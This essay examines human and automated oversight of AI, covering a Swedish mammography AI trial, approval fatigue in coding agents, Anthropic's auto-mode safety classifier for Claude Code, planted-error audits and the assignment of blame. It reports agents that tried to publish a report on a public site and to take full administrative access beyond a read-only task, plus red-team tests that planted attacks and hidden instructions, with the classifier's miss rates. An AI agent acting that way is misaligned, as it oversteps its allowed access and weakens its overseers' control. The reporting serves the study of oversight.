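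The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Many of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the AI group had no more of the least aggressive early tumours. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the slowest-growing grade, from 67 to 100. Nobody yet knows how many lives the earlier diagnoses will save.

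The radiologists often overruled the software's strongest warnings. For the riskiest 1% or so of mammograms, they were told to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of these women, dismissing about 400 of the 655 warnings. One reason may be that radiologists learn from later tests whether the women they call back have cancer, whereas a developer who approves a command rarely finds out whether it was safe.

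At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports limiting second readings but doesn't show that it's safe to skip the first. The software both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious spots, and the trial can't separate the two effects. All but two of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience, and the trial used only one AI system and one make of scanner.

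Where some outputs get no human review, someone has to check that the risk score still works. In the earlier example, a team read the riskiest 1,000 of 5,000 outputs, and the 4,000 it left unread contained five errors. Suppose the team also reads 300 of those 4,000 at random. If it finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the unread outputs are wrong. With a sample this size, the team would notice if the score had stopped working altogether. But if the number of errors in the unread outputs doubled to ten, the sample would still contain none almost half the time. The extra reading would also take up nearly a third of the team's capacity.

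### Approving plans and batches

A company can reduce approval fatigue by asking people to approve larger pieces of work less often. A developer can approve the agent's plan, let it work within fixed limits, and then review all the changes together, instead of approving sixty commands one by one. Mitchell and colleagues call this combined review "batch review" and argue that people judge related actions better side by side.

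Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, but nobody knows whether they catch the flawed plans. To find out, someone would have to plant flawed plans, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

The agent may also depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Reviewing the finished batch would reveal a departure from the plan, but too late if the agent had already deleted something it couldn't restore. The design therefore depends on limiting what the agent can do between the two reviews. If software stops the agent from deleting data or sending anything outside the company, the developer can reasonably review only the plan and the finished batch.

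### An automated reviewer as the default

The classifier that outperformed the 1,053 testers enforces limits of this kind. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, while large business customers still had to opt in. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. An action now goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies any permission rules the user has set, but ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code it liked.
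2. The classifier examines the remaining actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.
3. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside site. Anyone who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. At Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. It also stopped an agent that tried to use a role with full administrative control when its job was to set up read-only access to billing records.

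Outside groups have tested the classifier too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would normally do, so neither figure applies to ordinary work. Trajectory Labs tested attacks that hid instructions in material the agent would read. Without the classifier, these succeeded only about once in 1,100 attempts on Anthropic's latest models. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

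Step 4 can bring a person back after a long absence. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro left one agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Much like Bainbridge's plant operators, someone who returns to a blocked agent after hours away has to work out what it has been doing before she can judge its next command. But three blocks in a row are a clear sign of trouble, so she has more reason to read this request than the sixtieth routine prompt. Anthropic has not published figures on how well people judge these requests.

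An automated checker may share the agent's blind spots. Anthropic built both the agent and the classifier that checks it, and although it hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, the two could still misjudge the same command. The experiment with the testers showed that adding a human reviewer after the classifier hardly helps. A second barrier that doesn't rely on judgement is more promising. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous deletion commands outright, and the payroll company Gusto gives its agents narrow permissions, so that many harmful actions are impossible even if the classifier would approve them.

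People may also know less about what the agent does. A developer who never sees the commands knows her software only through the finished changes, and may be unable to fix it when it breaks. She loses more if she used to read the approval prompts, and so knew her system in detail, than if she clicked through them. Her employer could find out whether this matters by asking her to explain the work, as in a comprehension audit.

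Vorwerck's interviewees kept some work for themselves. An engineer at Gusto manually approves each step when the agent works on live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer reads every comment the agent drafts on a colleague's code before it goes out, and a manager at Garner Health does not let it send emails or messages on his behalf. The Gusto engineer's exception is about technical danger, while the other two are about communicating with other people in the user's name. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may not be typical.

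### Planting errors

Seeded errors are known mistakes planted in the work under review. An employer can use them to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it can't learn from approval figures alone. Airports have done this for years with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects on a screen. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, reduced misses.

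Mitchell and colleagues propose that missing planted errors should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The threshold needs care, because good reviewers miss some too. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80% of planted errors, and her employer wants to know if she has dropped to 50%. If the employer reacts to every miss, it will keep interrupting her when she is doing well. If it plants ten errors a week and reacts when she catches five or fewer, it will interrupt her needlessly in about 3% of normal weeks, and will notice the drop in about 62% of the weeks when she is catching only 50%. The employer also has to plant harmless items that look suspicious, since a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

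Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and they can't include kinds of mistake that nobody has thought of. They must also be harmless if the reviewer approves them, which is why Anthropic changed only the text on the testers' screens. A false diagnosis planted in a live patient record would be much harder to contain. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the results are also a form of workplace surveillance. If an employer uses them to decide who gets promoted, reviewers have a reason to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

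### Breaks, rotation and unaided practice

Research on watching for rare signals supports giving reviewers breaks. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching a dial for small jumps missed more of them after the first half-hour, but not if they alternated watching with half-hour rests. EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time.

Tiredness may matter less when experts do work they care about. In a 2016 trial covering 1.2 million women in England, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had two radiologists read each batch of mammograms in opposite orders, so that they would be tired for different women. These pairs found no more cancers than pairs who used the same order. Changing reviewers after 40 prompts might do more to prevent the coding testers' fall from 17% to 5%, and a company could easily test this.

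Rotating reviewers works better when each item can be reviewed independently. A radiologist taking over from a colleague can start on the next scan immediately because it is unrelated to the last one, but a developer who takes over an agent halfway through a long task first has to learn what it has done and why.

Regular practice without AI is meant to prevent deskilling, as manual flying does for pilots, but it can harm other people. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, as in the randomised trials of colonoscopy, a doctor who did 50 of her 1,000 yearly examinations without it would miss adenomas in about four more patients. Practising on stored cases would avoid this, and she would also learn at once whether she was right.

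The Swedish radiologists got some practice with every case because they read the images before they saw the software's marks. Answering first did not help in the heart-sound experiment, in which people lost confidence in their own answers. MASAI did not compare different orders, so it can't show whether hiding the marks at first made radiologists more accurate or preserved their skill. But hiding them took little extra time, and the trial's results were good.

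### Who takes the blame

All these designs reduce what a reviewer sees, but they may leave her just as responsible as before. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the people who built it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

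One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. Elish points out that others had designed the control room and that managers had ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters, without denying that the operators made the accident worse.

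In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The safety driver's job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors did not charge the company. She was at fault, but so was Uber, which relied on one person to stay alert for hours when she rarely had to intervene.

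Fear of blame can also change the reviewer's decision. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) imagine a specialist who judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy, but if she overrides it, she has to document and defend her decision and may be liable if the tool was right. She therefore has a reason to order the biopsy even if she trusts her own judgment. Making reviewers formally accountable can thus make them less willing to correct the AI.

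Ben Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that oversight rules can do harm from the start, because they legitimise bad systems. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests people can't do so reliably. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions if those decisions get "meaningful human review". Even if the review catches little, an agency can keep using the technology, and the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who did the reviewing.

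Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm in the decision at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could use the algorithm. An algorithm that violates people's rights or can't be trusted would be rejected, even if a person checked it.

Nobody knows how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they couldn't have promised human review, so the size of the legitimising effect is a guess. Green's process would delay useful tools, and a small town might not be able to afford the studies. But the test is sound, and it doesn't depend on his pessimism about people. Swedish breast screening could pass it, because there is evidence of what the radiologists contribute. An approval button would need more evidence than the fact that people click it 97%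 of the time.

### Testing medical AI without a doctor behind it

US medical law has a version of the loophole that Green describes. Congress exempted some software from regulation as a medical device if it only informs doctors and lets them review the basis for its advice, so the doctor's review replaces the regulator's. Price (2024), in *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop*, observes that this relies on doctors having the time, training and inclination to evaluate each recommendation, and that they may have none of these.

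Price wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, so that approval depends on the system's performance rather than on clinicians catching its mistakes. The Regulatory Review reports that, under his proposal, experts would check random samples of the system's work once it is on the market. Part of his case is about access, since an AI tool that diagnoses eye disease is most valuable where there is no eye specialist. He told Michigan Law that if a specialist has to confirm every answer, "you just lost the value of the tool".

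In a commentary, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen reply that hospitals should fix the clinician's job instead of designing systems to do without it. On this view, doctors miss errors because hospitals don't give them the conditions they need to catch them. According to Duke Health, their framework builds four conditions for meaningful oversight into every stage, from buying a system to retiring it.

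MASAI is good evidence for the reply, since radiologists with a well-designed task rejected most of the software's strongest warnings without missing more cancers. But a Swedish screening programme has specialists available for this work, while a village clinic may have none, and its patients would be choosing between an unsupervised tool and no diagnosis. Both sides also need the test that Price proposes, because nobody can tell whether the doctor improves on the system unless someone measures the system by itself.

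The harder part of Price's proposal is checking tools after approval. He cites a pneumonia detector that worked at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital's equipment and surroundings instead of the disease. Spot-checks would have to catch such failures at each site. If a clinic checked 100 cases a year and raised the alarm when ten or more were wrong, it would miss a doubling of the tool's error rate from 5% to 10% in about 45% of years. Small clinics would have to pool their results, which works only if the tool fails in the same way at all of them.

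### Decisions to reserve for people

Price also notes that people want a doctor involved for different reasons. A regulator may want accuracy, while a patient may want someone who puts her interests first, or may feel that a machine's decision offends her dignity. Evidence about accuracy can't settle whether the patient's reasons justify keeping a doctor involved, so people designing oversight could also ask which decisions should stay with humans even if their review corrects no errors.

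We can't require human judgement for every decision. Green cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq's argument against a general right to a human decision, and Reuben Binns's argument that justice for individuals requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. It seems right to separate such decisions from questions of fact. Whether a scan shows a bleed is a question of fact, and a patient gains little from having a person answer it less accurately than an AI would. Decisions about whether to stop treating someone, how long to imprison her or whether to take her child away also depend on what people owe one another. She should be able to put her case to somebody who can be moved by it and who has to live with the decision.

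Such a rule harms some people and helps others. Suppose a parole board hears 1,000 cases a year and wrongly predicts whether the prisoner will reoffend in 30% of them, while software would be wrong in 25%. If the board makes the whole decision, it makes 50 more mistakes a year than the software would, and each one either keeps someone in prison needlessly or leads to another crime. The board could avoid most of these by accepting the software's estimate of the risk and deciding only how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison, a judgement that can't be scored for accuracy. But members may treat the estimate as the decision itself, as many reviewers do.

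The total review time depends on how many decisions the rule covers. At 45 minutes each, the parole cases take 750 hours for each member who hears them, which is manageable for a state. A bank that had to spend 15 minutes on each of a million loan applications would need about 140 full-time staff. It would probably allow 20 seconds per application instead, and reviewers would sign off on the software's decisions without properly examining them. Requiring human review only for refusals would reduce the workload. If the bank turned down a fifth of applicants, 28 staff could spend 15 minutes on each refusal, but nobody would check for loans that the software should have refused.

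People could also have the right to choose a decision by software. A prisoner who thinks the parole board is prejudiced against her may prefer the software, and denying her that choice doesn't obviously protect anyone's dignity. But if the board has a six-month queue and the software gives a decision the same day, many prisoners will choose the software because they can't wait.

If oversight is partly meant to preserve moral capacity, the people who decide must form their own view. They could use a Socratic assistant, but not software that recommends an answer. Trainees would also need to decide ordinary cases, not only hard ones, which would take more of their time.
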